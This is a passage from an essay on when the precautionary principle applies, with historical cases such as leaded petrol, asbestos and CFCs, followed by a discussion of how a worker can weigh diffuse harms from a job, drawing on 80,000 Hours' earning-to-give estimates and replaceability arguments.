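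Sunstein gives little evidence for the charge that people choose the principle's targets out of self-interest. He says that European farmers invoke precaution against genetically modified crops to hold back American competitors, who are much more likely to grow them. This is plausible, but a farmer can profit from a ban and also sincerely fear the crops. Sunstein also thinks that many people who invoke the principle want to protect the vulnerable. His psychological explanation is that people fear whatever is easiest to imagine, which would lead them to choose targets badly even if they were sincere and had nothing to gain.

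We would have better evidence of self-interest if the same farmers dropped their demand for precaution whenever they had to pay for it, for example when the suspect product was a pesticide they used themselves. Even then, we could not judge from their motives whether the modified crops were safe.

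## In which cases does the principle apply most clearly?

We can ask whether a precaution is worth taking, whatever people's motives for demanding it. Suppose a harm of size H has probability p, and a precaution would certainly prevent it. The precaution costs C and has dangers of its own, with an expected harm of R. By expected value, the precaution is worth taking if p × H is greater than C + R.

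If H is 1,000, C is 10 and R is 5, precaution is justified at any probability of harm above 1.5%. Two scientists who estimated that probability at 5% and 60% would therefore agree about what to do. If C were 200 and R were 100, the break-even probability would be 30%, and the same two scientists would disagree.

The case for precaution is clearest when the decision doesn't depend on a good estimate of the probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends a break-even test for regulators who know only the range of possible outcomes. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

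### Five features

The principle applies most clearly in cases with five features. Four follow directly from the formula: the harm would be severe, there is some reason to think it might happen, the precaution requires little sacrifice, and taking it creates no comparable danger. The fifth is that we might learn more by waiting, which matters whenever someone can postpone the risky step.

Many writers argue that the principle applies most clearly when the possible harm is severe. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols restricts her version to catastrophes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sets eight conditions covering what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know about it and which precautions are appropriate. Randall requires a threat of "disproportionate" harm.

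David Resnik, another philosopher, puts more weight on evidence. He says people should take reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. He counts a threat as plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as an analogy with a known danger, even if people think it almost impossible. That standard seems too lenient when the precaution is expensive, because a probability near zero makes the expected harm (p × H) small unless the harm itself is enormous.

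The Rio Declaration and Steel's efficiency test both favour cheap precautions. Chisholm and Clarke recommend "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if the feared harm was never going to happen. A precaution that looks expensive can also be cheap compared with a single past mistake. Slides from CCCEP (2015), a British research centre on climate economics, put the cost of REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, at €2–4 billion over ten years. Cleaning up soil and sites contaminated with PCBs cost about €15 billion between 1971 and 2018, excluding any damage to health. If REACH prevents one mistake of that size, it will save roughly four to seven times what it costs.

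Sunstein and Steel both insist on looking for dangers that the precaution itself could create, and Randall prefers remedies that produce evidence. Gardiner's conditions for using maximin overlap with much of this, but they don't consider whether a remedy produces evidence.

Governments and firms have often failed to take even obvious precautions, which counts against the objection, raised by Steel against Gardiner, that the principle is trivial when applied to clear cases.

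### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong principle, defends two narrower principles of his own in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He proposes that governments take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he proposes that they pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

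*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for the first principle. People sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters even after allowing for its low probability. Politicians delay without good reason when the costs of a precaution come now and the benefits come in the distant future. And sometimes nobody knows the probability. Anyone who maximises expected value could accept the first two reasons, which are about human failings, but the third calls for a different rule.

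In his 2024 paper, Sunstein finds that whether to use maximin depends on the stakes. In one example, a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million, and nobody can assign probabilities. A regulator following maximin would ban it to avoid losing the $10 million. Sunstein would first ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would give up by avoiding it. If the possible loss were a trillion dollars and the possible gain $10 million, a ban would look much better.

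Regulators can often answer both questions without probabilities, but the answers don't always favour precaution. Sunstein thinks eliminating the worst cases for artificial intelligence would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Eliminating every pandemic risk might require people to stay at home indefinitely.

Irreversible harm is hard to define. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. He distinguishes two meanings that are more useful. One is the loss of something distinctive or unique, such as a species, and the other is the loss of flexibility. A town that builds a car park on an ordinary field loses nothing unique, but it loses flexibility because it can't easily undo the decision.

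### The value of waiting

We can calculate the value of flexibility. For example, an irreversible project might yield 10 but have a 50% chance of also causing a loss of 16, making it worth 10 if safe and −6 if harmful. Waiting a year would cost 1.

| | Project is safe (50%) | Project is harmful (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Wait, learn the truth, build only if safe | 9 | −1 | 4 |
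| Wait, learn nothing, build anyway | 9 | −7 | 1 |

Building now has an expected value of 2, so an official who asked only whether the benefits exceed the expected harm would approve the project. But if a year's research is certain to reveal the truth, waiting is worth 4. If the research might fail, in which case waiting is worth only 1, waiting is still better as long as the chance of success is above one third, the point at which both options are worth 2.

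The research needn't be perfect either. Suppose it always gives an answer, but is right only 80% of the time. Half the time the answer will be "safe", and the project will then be worth 10 − (20% × 16) = 6.8. The other half of the time the builders will cancel and get nothing. The average is 3.4, or 2.4 after subtracting 1 for the delay, which is still better than building now. Waiting is better only if the accuracy is above 75%.

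Waiting is valuable here because the project is irreversible. If the builders could demolish a harmful project at the first sign of trouble and lose only 1 in total, building now would be worth (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5, and they should not wait.

"Waiting" in this example means holding back the risky activity. People who demand more research before regulating something already on sale also describe the delay as waiting, but the public remains exposed in the meantime. Sunstein notes that delaying regulation can lead to many deaths, and that regulators usually can't calculate whether delay is worthwhile because they lack the information they are waiting for.

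A year's delay is also useless against a harm that takes twenty years to appear.

### The argument from ruin

Some writers think that one feature can be enough on its own. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that when a harm could destroy an entire system, such as humanity or the biosphere, people should not weigh it against benefits at all. Their argument has four steps:

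1. Ruin is a loss from which nobody recovers, like a gambler losing the last of his money.
2. People who keep taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined.
3. Ruin lasts forever, so its cost is infinite. Even a tiny probability of an infinite cost outweighs any finite benefit.
4. Anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of ruin must therefore show that it is almost certainly safe. Others don't have to show that it is harmful.

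If each exposure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the total chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000.

To keep the principle from forbidding everything, Taleb and colleagues apply it only to harm that can spread through the whole system. Crossing the road doesn't qualify, because a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic doesn't cause pedestrians elsewhere to do the same. Taleb and colleagues also leave vaccines and small quantities of nuclear power to ordinary risk management, because they consider the possible damage local. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because these can breed with wild plants and farmers grow them over huge areas.

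The distinction between local and spreading harm is useful for harms that nobody can name. Taleb and colleagues think people can often tell whether damage would spread through a system even when they don't know what the damage will be. A country that relies on one variety of potato is in danger even if nobody can say which disease will arrive.

The arithmetic is less useful than it seems because it assumes that the risk stays the same each time, when people may learn to reduce it. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with every exposure, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000. Treating ruin as an infinite loss causes a worse problem, because refusing a technology might also end in ruin. *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2019) draws on the physicist David Deutsch to make this objection, arguing that current knowledge is full of flaws that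 might destroy civilisation and that people may need new knowledge to survive. If both options have some chance of an infinite loss, comparing their expected losses can't show which to choose.

Taleb and colleagues respond to a similar point about famine by comparing growing modified crops to prevent hunger with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that better farming policies would be enough. They also treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, so the principle doesn't rule out everyday actions. New technologies have no such record, so someone still has to judge whether a particular threat is credible.

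Biologists have attacked the case against modified crops on that point. Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, objects that these crops have no common risk. Breeders can remove the same type of starch from two potatoes, from one by splicing genes and from the other by causing random mutations, and only the first would fall under the ban. The University of Georgia's Parrott Lab says the feared path to global starvation ignores biological constraints, though starvation is only one of the harms that concern Taleb and colleagues.

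Taleb and colleagues answered another biologist in *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), which cites a US National Academy of Sciences ranking of mutation breeding as the breeding method most likely to have unintended genetic effects. They reply that engineered changes are usually larger, and that engineers remove the obvious faults and leave the hidden ones. They may be right, but this suggests testing each crop according to how much it has changed, rather than restricting one technique.

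By 2024, Sunstein thought genetically modified crops and nuclear power looked "badly out of date" as examples for maximin. Taleb and colleagues would compare a record without disaster to surviving several rounds of Russian roulette, which is no evidence that the gun is empty.

### Leaded petrol

The danger of leaded petrol was clear without assuming infinite costs. In the early 1920s, engineers found that tetraethyl lead, a lead compound, stopped engines from "knocking", which allowed them to build more powerful ones. People had known since Roman times that lead damages the nerves and brain. Writing about lead poisoning in the 18th century, Benjamin Franklin complained about "how long a useful truth may be known" before people act on it.

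The first victims were easy to identify. Oxford Lead Symposium reports more than 300 cases of acute poisoning, several of them fatal, in the factories that made the additive. In 1924, about 15 workers were put in straitjackets. The US Surgeon General called a conference of health experts and industry in 1925, and sales stopped temporarily.

Experts disagreed about how leaded petrol would affect the general public. Needleman and Gee report that many warned of likely effects on public health, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second *Late lessons* report. No one had yet measured those effects, because few people had been breathing the exhaust for long. A committee studied drivers and garage workers for some months, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further study. Sales resumed in 1926.

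This case belongs in the bottom row of the table on waiting. The government secured a delay, but a study lasting months could not reveal what small doses do to children over many years. A longer ban might have revealed more if someone had done independent research during it. Once sales resumed, the public was exposed during any further wait for proof.

The harm to the public was diffuse. Each car emitted a little lead, millions of people breathed it, and no parent could show that their child would have done better at school without it. If lead lowered every child's IQ by 3 points, a teacher with thirty pupils would not notice. But in a city of 100,000 children, where IQ would otherwise average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the number of children with an IQ below 70 would rise from about 2,300 to 3,600, and the number above 130 would fall from about 2,300 to 1,400.

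Precaution in 1925 would have meant that drivers had to accept weaker engines for a while or use a different additive. Engineers already knew that alcohol also reduced knocking, though it was more expensive. But no driver would have been in danger without lead, and removing it became more expensive later, when refineries and car makers had built their products around it.

Governments began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters, as refiners took lead out of petrol and manufacturers stopped soldering food cans with it. Europe finished its phase-out only in 2005, so sales had continued for eighty years after a credible public warning.

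In 1925, the harm to the public was diffuse but not unknown. The factory poisonings had shown experts what the poison was, how it entered the body and how severe its effects were at high doses. The experts lacked only proof that the lower doses in the street would also do harm.

It is less certain that the principle would have changed the outcome. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats the first *Late lessons* report's conclusion that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more in these cases than a lack of trusted information. A rule against using uncertainty as an excuse doesn't help much if officials have other reasons to do nothing.

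### Asbestos and the ozone layer

The clear precaution against asbestos depends on the date. Britain introduced rules to control dust in asbestos factories in 1931, 25 years after the suspicions of 1906. At that point, the best precaution was probably to enforce such rules strictly and extend them to everyone who cut or installed the material. Fans and water sprays are fairly cheap, and they preserve the fire protection that made asbestos popular.

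A total ban in 1931 would have been a harder decision, since builders would have needed another way to fireproof ships and schools, and nobody had yet connected asbestos with mesothelioma. Once scientists made that connection, the case for replacing asbestos was much stronger, but European countries went on using it for decades. Because the cancer usually appears decades after exposure, people continue to fall ill long after a ban. The environmental news site edie reports hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma (*Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*).

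The ozone layer is a better case for precaution, because some people acted on a theory. The chemists who warned about CFCs in 1974 had worked out how sunlight in the stratosphere makes these gases release chlorine, which destroys ozone, but they had not observed any damage. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so anyone who waited to observe damage would have to live with the effects of whatever had already been released.

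CFCs were easier to replace in some products than in others. Spray cans could use a pump or a different gas, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Manufacturers had adopted CFCs in refrigerators partly because earlier refrigerants were poisonous or flammable, so an immediate ban there might have brought those dangers back. A sensible regulator in 1974 could have banned CFC sprays and funded research on alternative refrigerants.

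Governments agreed to international limits on CFCs in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. CHE (2013), in slides based on United Nations figures, credits action from that year with avoiding 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. CFCs also warm the climate, and although most people who demanded the controls were thinking about ozone, the controls avoided the equivalent of 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over two decades.

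### How often is precaution a false alarm?

The *Late lessons* reports are mostly about ignored warnings that turned out to be right. For the first volume, according to edie, the European Environment Agency also looked for precautions that proved unnecessary, but couldn't find an example strong enough to include. It suggested two for later study: the end of sewage dumping in the North Sea and the effort to fix the "millennium bug" in computers. The millennium bug shows why such examples are hard to find, because programmers spent years correcting dates and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, which could mean either that the danger was small or that the corrections worked.

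In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed authorities on regulation to collect 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Only four met their definition of a regulatory false positive, in which a government regulates a risk that is minor or doesn't exist. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the question, and in some, nobody had regulated anything.

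The false alarms that Hansen and Tickner discuss in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* include swine flu and food irradiation. In 1976, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disease. Many governments restricted food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, calls the idea of the study excellent but objects to how Hansen and colleagues carried it out. He says they used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". If scientists have not shown whether a chemical is harmful, the concern about it may still turn out to be a false alarm, so it is premature to count the case as a success for precaution.

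The selection of cases is a bigger limitation. Four out of 88 is the share of accusations that held up, not the share of precautions that were unnecessary. Suppose governments took 1,000 precautions, of which 100 were unnecessary. If critics spotted 4 of those 100 and wrongly complained about 84 of the other 900, a researcher collecting their complaints would find 4 false alarms in 88 cases, or about 5%, when the true rate was 10%. With different numbers, the true rate could be far higher or lower. Some false alarms may never attract a complaint, especially if a regulator keeps a harmless product off the market and nobody finds out how useful it would have been.

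So the study is good evidence that critics' favourite examples are weak. It is only weak evidence of how often precaution goes wrong, and even the true rate wouldn't show whether precaution is worthwhile. In the first example of this section, the precaution cost 15 and prevented a harm of 1,000. If the probability of harm is 5%, 19 of every 20 precautions will be false alarms. Twenty such precautions cost 300 and prevent a loss of 1,000.

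### Power lines and dams

Power lines are a case in which the evidence of harm was weak but some precautions were very cheap. In the 1980s, some studies had found more leukaemia among children living near power lines, but others had not, and nobody knew how such weak magnetic fields could cause cancer. In 1989, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a policy of "prudent avoidance", which meant looking for ways to keep people out of the fields but adopting only those that were reasonable given their cost and the state of the science.

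Colorado's utility regulators wrote the policy into their rules. When a company plans a new power line, it can route the line away from schools and hospitals, put the wires on taller towers, or arrange them so their fields partly cancel. Sweden, Australia and several other countries adopted similar policies.

A hypothetical example shows why the steps should stay small. Suppose a new power line has a 1% chance of causing one case of leukaemia, which society would pay $10 million to prevent. Avoiding that risk is worth $100,000. Moving the route by a few hundred metres for $50,000 is reasonable, but burying the line for $20 million would cost more than it was worth even if the illness were certain.

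Large hydroelectric dams pose a different problem. OECD's *The PP as a regulatory approach*, a chapter on energy, describes how dams first looked like a clean source of electricity that also prevented floods. People later found that dams harm many fish species, dry out marshes and deprive coastal deltas of the sediment that sustains them. A dam can also burst. But a country that refuses to build one may suffer more floods and burn more coal, and wind and solar power, which vary with the weather, don't fully replace a steady supply.

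The OECD thinks obvious precautionary choices are rare in energy for this reason, and the same difficulty arises with nuclear shutdowns. Regulators first have to work out which choice is the cautious one. For technologies that could help the climate but might do harm, the OECD recommends gradual introduction and strict monitoring. This suits hydrogen, which a city can try in ten buses before it buys a thousand. It is less useful for a dam, which can't generate electricity until it is built.

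### Scoring the cases

The scores below are rough judgements based on what people could have known at the time.

| Case | Severe or irreversible harm | Credible evidence or mechanism | Cheap precaution | No comparable danger on the other side | Prospect of learning by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only with years of research |
| Asbestos dust, 1931 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for dust control | Yes, for dust control | Slow |
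| CFC sprays, 1974 | Yes | Yes, a mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modified crops, 2014 | Disputed | Weak for global ruin | No, for a general ban | No | Yes, crop by crop |
| Power lines, 1989 | Yes, for a sick child | Weak | Yes, for new routes | Yes, for new routes | Yes |
| A large dam | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Scheduling software, no named harm | Unknown | No | Asking is cheap, resigning isn't | Unknown | Yes, by asking customers |

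CFC sprays score highest, and they are also the case in which some firms and governments acted before anyone had observed the damage. Leaded petrol scores nearly as well. It scores lowest in the last column because the harm was too slow and thinly spread for a quick study to find.

Several scores apply to a particular precaution rather than to the danger, so dust control and a total ban on asbestos would get different rows, as would moving a power line and burying it. The programmer's row covers two precautions, and only the cheaper one, asking her customers, resembles what regulators did about power lines.

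## How can a worker judge whether a job does diffuse harm?

The programmer can ask her customers how they use the software, but she still has to decide what answers would count against the job. She could treat the job as harmful until she shows that it is safe, or as harmless until a critic shows the harm. This choice about the burden of proof matters a great deal because most of the evidence will never turn up.

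Suppose a worker is choosing among 100 jobs. Ten of them do serious diffuse harm, but she can find out whether a job is harmful for only 20 of the 100, including two of the harmful ones. If she accepts only jobs proven safe, she can take any of 18 jobs but must turn down 72 harmless ones. If she rejects only jobs proven harmful, she turns down two and may end up in any of the other eight harmful ones.

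Even without proof that a job does or doesn't do harm, a worker can also ask how large the harm would have to be to change her decision. Sunstein's break-even test applies the same reasoning to regulations.

### The Goldman Sachs estimate

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, became known for promoting *earning to give*, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Critics objected that the best-paid jobs, above all in finance, do more harm than the donations do good. 80,000 Hours' *Show me the harm* (2013) leaves these critics to prove their case and estimates how much harm they would have to find:

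1. The average employee of the investment bank Goldman Sachs earned about $500,000 a year, and could give half of it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets.
2. That $250,000 would save about 100 lives, at $2,500 each.
3. For the job to do more harm than the gift does good, the employee would have to cause 100 deaths a year, or something equally bad.
4. Goldman had 32,000 staff, so if all of them were equally harmful, the bank would have to cause 3.2 million deaths a year. About 55 million people died each year in the whole world.

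Goldman made about 3% of the American financial industry's profits. If the rest of the industry were as harmful relative to its profits, it would have to cause about 107 million deaths a year, nearly twice as many as occur worldwide.

Saving a life now costs more. *Our Top Charities* (September 2025), a list by the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the cost at $5,500 for the Against Malaria Foundation. Goldman Sachs' figures have also changed. The bank spent $18.9 billion on pay and benefits in 2025 and ended the year with 47,400 staff, or about $399,000 per employee, according to its *Full Year and Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Results* (2026).

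| | 2013 estimate | 2013 bank, current cost per life | Current bank and cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gift per employee | $250,000 | $250,000 | $199,000 |
| Cost of saving a life | $2,500 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| Lives saved per employee | 100 | 45 | 36 |
| Staff | 32,000 | 32,000 | 47,400 |
| Deaths the bank would have to cause each year | 3.2 million | 1.5 million | 1.7 million |

The threshold has fallen by almost half, but it is still far above anything critics allege. 80,000 Hours reports that the harshest critics blame the 2008 financial crisis for hundreds of thousands of deaths and for pushing about 100 million more people into poverty. Leaving the poverty aside, if a crisis killed 500,000 people every twenty years, that would average 25,000 deaths a year across the whole industry.

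The number of staff doesn't affect the threshold. Half of the $18.9 billion payroll, divided by $5,500, is 1.7 million however many people share it. So the threshold depends on how much the staff could give away, not on what the bank does. If they gave 1% of their pay, it would drop to about 34,000 deaths. If they gave nothing, any net harm would be too much. The estimate is a good defence of a banker who gives away a fortune, but it doesn't defend one who keeps the money or show that banking is harmless.

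### What the average hides

The estimate also divides the harm equally among the staff, even though their jobs range from trading derivatives to resetting passwords. If 320 of the 32,000 employees did all the harm, the bank would have to cause only about 14,500 deaths a year for those employees' harm to outweigh their donations, at the current cost of saving a life.

A new recruit may also do more or less harm than the average worker. 80,000 Hours expects a recruit to do less harm than the average banker, since the bank has already taken its best opportunities for profit and would partly make up for a missing employee. But it acknowledges in a footnote that a recruit could do more. Suppose 20,000 bankers do useful work worth 10 points each, and the other 12,000 make money by misleading customers, doing 5 points of harm each. The bank does 140,000 points of good overall, but it might be hiring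 only people to mislead customers, in which case a recruit would do harm. 80,000 Hours thinks this doesn't affect its main argument. That seems right for a banker who gives away $250,000, because the threshold leaves so much room for error, but it could easily matter in a job closer to break-even.

Most diffuse harms aren't deaths, but the method can still measure them. 80,000 Hours treats 100 lives as 4,000 quality-adjusted life years (years in full health), so we can compare a death with many bad nights. Suppose 100,000 warehouse workers each lose 1% of a healthy year annually because of the scheduling software. The total is 1,000 healthy years annually, equivalent to 25 lives. If the programmer's firm has 200 employees, her average share is five healthy years. If she earns $120,000 and gives a tenth of it to the Against Malaria Foundation, she saves about 2.2 lives, or 87 healthy years,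 roughly 17 times her share of the harm.

To do the calculation, the programmer needs the number of workers and the loss to each of them. She can look up the number of workers, but she still needs a basis for the 1% loss.

### If someone else would take the job

So far this section has assumed that the employee's share of the harm would disappear if she left. That is usually too simple, because someone else may take the job and cause some of the same harm. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If the next applicant would have saved nine, Sophie saves only one extra life a week by taking the job.

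The same subtraction works for harm. If the programmer's work does 10 units of harm a year and her replacement's would do 9, she adds 1 unit by staying. If the replacement cares less about night shifts and would do 12, the programmer prevents 2 units by staying.

MacAskill defends some controversial careers on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do the job, and this defence works best when the harm is diffuse. A petrochemical engineer helps to emit carbon dioxide, which harms everybody slightly. If her replacement would have caused the same emissions, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. The defence is weaker for a trader who speculates on wheat, because his trades hurt different people from the ones his replacement would have hurt. MacAskill thinks the trader's job can still be acceptable if the harm is an unintended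 side effect and the good is much greater, so he would not accept bombing a factory to save 101 civilians if the bombs killed 100 others.

80,000 Hours apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for oversimplifying the argument that someone else would take the job anyway, including when presenting it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. The argument shows that people make less difference than they appear to, but not how much less. A worker who adds only half of a large harm still adds a large harm. The employer may also find nobody else at the same salary, or only somebody noticeably worse at the job.

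Suppose there is a 20% chance that the programmer's post stays empty if she leaves. If someone fills it, the harm is 9, so the expected harm without her is 80% × 9 = 7.2. By staying she adds 10 − 7.2 = 2.8, nearly three times the answer from the simple subtraction.

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, also points out that the replacement leaves another job, which somebody else fills, and so on down a chain. If the programmer's replacement would otherwise have written software for hospitals, her resignation will also affect hospitals, and she has almost no chance of finding out how.

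Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, examined 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany to see how easily firms replace people. The remaining workers' wages rose on average, mostly in the same occupation as the person who died. This should not happen if firms can instantly hire an equivalent person at the going wage, and Jäger and colleagues conclude that replacing workers is expensive. In an earlier version of the study, Jäger and Heining (2022) found that when a high-skilled or specialised worker died, colleagues in *other* occupations earned less. A sudden death is harder to cover than a resignation with three months' notice, so these results probably overstate how much the programmer's departure would affect her firm, but they make it hard to believe that it would have no effect.

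In *Moral Decision-Making for a Job Search*, Schultz rejects the excuse that someone else will take the job, because when fewer people are willing to do certain work, employers must raise wages until somebody accepts or give up on the work. This is a good reason to think that refusing a job has some effect, but not that each refusal leaves the industry with one fewer worker. If 100 people refuse jobs in an industry and it ends up with 30 fewer workers, each refusal has reduced the workforce by an average of 0.3 workers.

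*If you want to do the most good*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's Practical Ethics blog, objects that the replaceability argument sets no limit of its own and would justify dealing drugs or dropping a nuclear bomb, as long as an equally capable person was ready to step in. MacAskill had excluded such "reprehensible" careers, partly because a morally sensitive person couldn't bring herself to pursue them and partly because they would give philanthropy a bad name. The post answers that people who do terrible things often think well of themselves, and that bankers didn't have a good name either.

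Those answers seem right, but the post deliberately leaves out MacAskill's other reasons, which concern the victims and make up most of the case against being a hit man. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell made this point in a comment. A hit man violates someone's rights even if another person would have done the killing, whereas a law-abiding banker mostly contributes to harm indirectly, and replaceability could matter there. The post's author replied with an example of ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own, though all ten jobs are plainly wrong.

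So a small share in a harm is no excuse in itself. But the poisoners know what the doses will do together and intend it. The author also suggests that it may matter whether a bad effect is foreseeable, and the programmer cannot foresee one.

### A procedure for harmful jobs

*Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, a later article from 80,000 Hours, puts most of the burden of proof on the worker. It advises people to avoid, by default, any job that directly causes significant harm, even if the benefits seem larger. 80,000 Hours still thinks that every job has some bad effects, so a worker has to judge how much harm a job does and in what way.

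One reason for the default is that harmful jobs have hidden harms. They can damage a person's reputation and her friends' reputations, harm her character, wear down her motivation, leave her with less useful skills and make the same job more acceptable to people who won't donate anything. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* uses Sam Bankman-Fried as its example of lost reputation. He said he was earning to give as head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Prosecutors charged him with fraud in December 2022, and the scandal also hurt the causes he had claimed to support.

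These harms are hidden only because people forget to count them. Most of them depend on the job being disreputable or at least looking that way. Nobody thinks badly of scheduling software, so the programmer would have few of these harms to count.

Another reason is over-optimism. Suppose someone compares twenty jobs that all really do 20 times as much good as harm, and her estimates may be wrong by a factor of up to five in either direction. She will pick the job that looks best, which could easily appear to do nearly 100 times as much good as harm. Wanting the salary makes her even more likely to overestimate the good a job does relative to its harm.

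Moral uncertainty also matters, because someone who thinks that only consequences count might be wrong. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, only 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. 80,000 Hours concludes that it is safer to avoid jobs that are wrong according to other moral views, if there are good alternatives. This is also a precautionary argument, but the risk it addresses is a mistake about ethics.

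The procedure itself has three steps:

1. If the harms, including the hidden ones, are larger than the benefits, refuse the job.
2. If the benefits are almost certainly at least 100 times larger than the harms, the job is probably acceptable. People who care mainly about consequences might settle for 10 times, and people who care more about rules might want 1,000.
3. If the benefits are between 1 and 100 times larger, ask whether the job harms people as a means to an end, whether they haven't consented, and whether the arrangement exploits anyone or is unjust. If the answer to any of these is yes, it is probably best to refuse.

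When the harm is only a side effect, 80,000 Hours suggests that benefits two to five times as large could be enough. It describes the figure of 100 as a rough impression of what philosophers think, so the difference between 95 and 105 doesn't matter. The ratios also apply only when people know how large the benefits and harms are, so in practice people need to be more careful.

The programmer's answers depend on how her customers use the software. If it saves money by matching staff to orders, any lost sleep is a side effect. But if it saves money by letting a warehouse cut rest breaks, the savings come from harming the workers, and the lower ratio doesn't apply.

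### Checking the finance case

80,000 Hours applies the procedure to someone who earns $200,000 in finance and gives $50,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. It counts $1 given to a random American as one unit of good. A dollar given to very poor people through the charity GiveDirectly does at least 20 units of good, and a dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation does about four times as much, or 80 units. The donation therefore does 50,000 × 80 = 4 million units of good, as much as giving $4 million to random Americans.

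There are two estimates of harm on the other side. One puts the damage from jobs that make a financial crisis more likely at $42,000 a year. The other puts the cost of finance workers in general to the economy at about 30% of their salary, which 80,000 Hours gives as roughly $70,000, although 30% of a $200,000 salary is $60,000. The second figure probably comes from 80,000 Hours' *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017), which converts a survey by the economists Benjamin Lockwood, Charles Nathanson and Glen Weyl into a cost per job. It puts the cost of a finance job at $104,000 on an average income of $318,933. That is about a third of income, or about $65,000 for someone earning $200,000, so the discrepancy looks like loose rounding.

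The economists counted as waste all the extra fees that investors pay to managers who try to beat the market, because share and bond prices have become no better at predicting earnings since 1960. Their estimate leaves out financial crises. If a job wastes fees and also makes a crisis more likely, a worker should add the two harms together.

The Roosevelt Institute (2016), which is very critical of the industry, estimated the excess cost of American finance at up to $22.7 trillion between 1990 and 2023, including the 2008 crisis. Divided over that period and among the 6.2 million people who worked in finance and insurance in 2017, this is about $107,000 per worker a year.

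| Yearly harm per worker | Amount | $4 million donation divided by the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Greater chance of a crisis | $42,000 | 95 |
| Wasted fees | $70,000 | 57 |
| Both | $112,000 | 36 |
| Roosevelt Institute's high estimate | $107,000 | 37 |

80,000 Hours says that the benefits are over 50 times larger than the harms, which is true of each harm separately but not of the two together. The ratios also depend heavily on the exchange rate. If the money went to GiveDirectly, the donation would be worth $1 million and every ratio would be a quarter as large, between 9 and 24.

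The donations still do far more good than the job does harm, at least for an average job. But none of the ratios reaches 100, so the case depends on the questions in step 3. Those questions are needed because a thief who stole $1 million from random Americans and gave it all to the Against Malaria Foundation would, by this arithmetic, do 80 times as much good as harm, a better ratio than most of the finance workers in the table have. 80,000 Hours rules out stealing in order to give, and the questions about means and consent explain why.

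The same questions distinguish finance jobs with similar salaries. Before 2008, some people sold mortgages that they knew the buyers probably couldn't afford, and hid the risk, so the people harmed hadn't consented to it. A hedge fund trader who profits at the expense of other frequent traders is more like someone winning at poker, since most of the losers are wealthy and understand the risks. An asset manager who never beats the market wastes his clients' money, but 80,000 Hours doesn't think it wrong to take the job and donate the salary, as long as he doesn't deceive them.

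### Would it be legal if people knew?

Jeff Kaufman, in *Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic*, considers someone who might work in the oil industry. To estimate the harm, she would need to know how much extra oil the company would produce because of her, whether cheap oil replaces coal, how likely extreme warming is and how much cheap energy helps people out of poverty. Few people will work all this out before accepting a job, and often the estimate can't be made.

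Kaufman suggests avoiding work that is illegal, or that would be illegal if the public knew what it involved. Societies already have laws against profitable activities that harm other people. These laws are written on the assumption that people keep the profits, so donors get no special allowance. The rule also protects workers from their own bias, because they don't get to decide how harmful their jobs are. Since laws are slow to change, the rule also covers work that an informed public would ban. Kaufman expects this would include, for example, some research on which viruses could cause pandemics, and work on very powerful AI systems.

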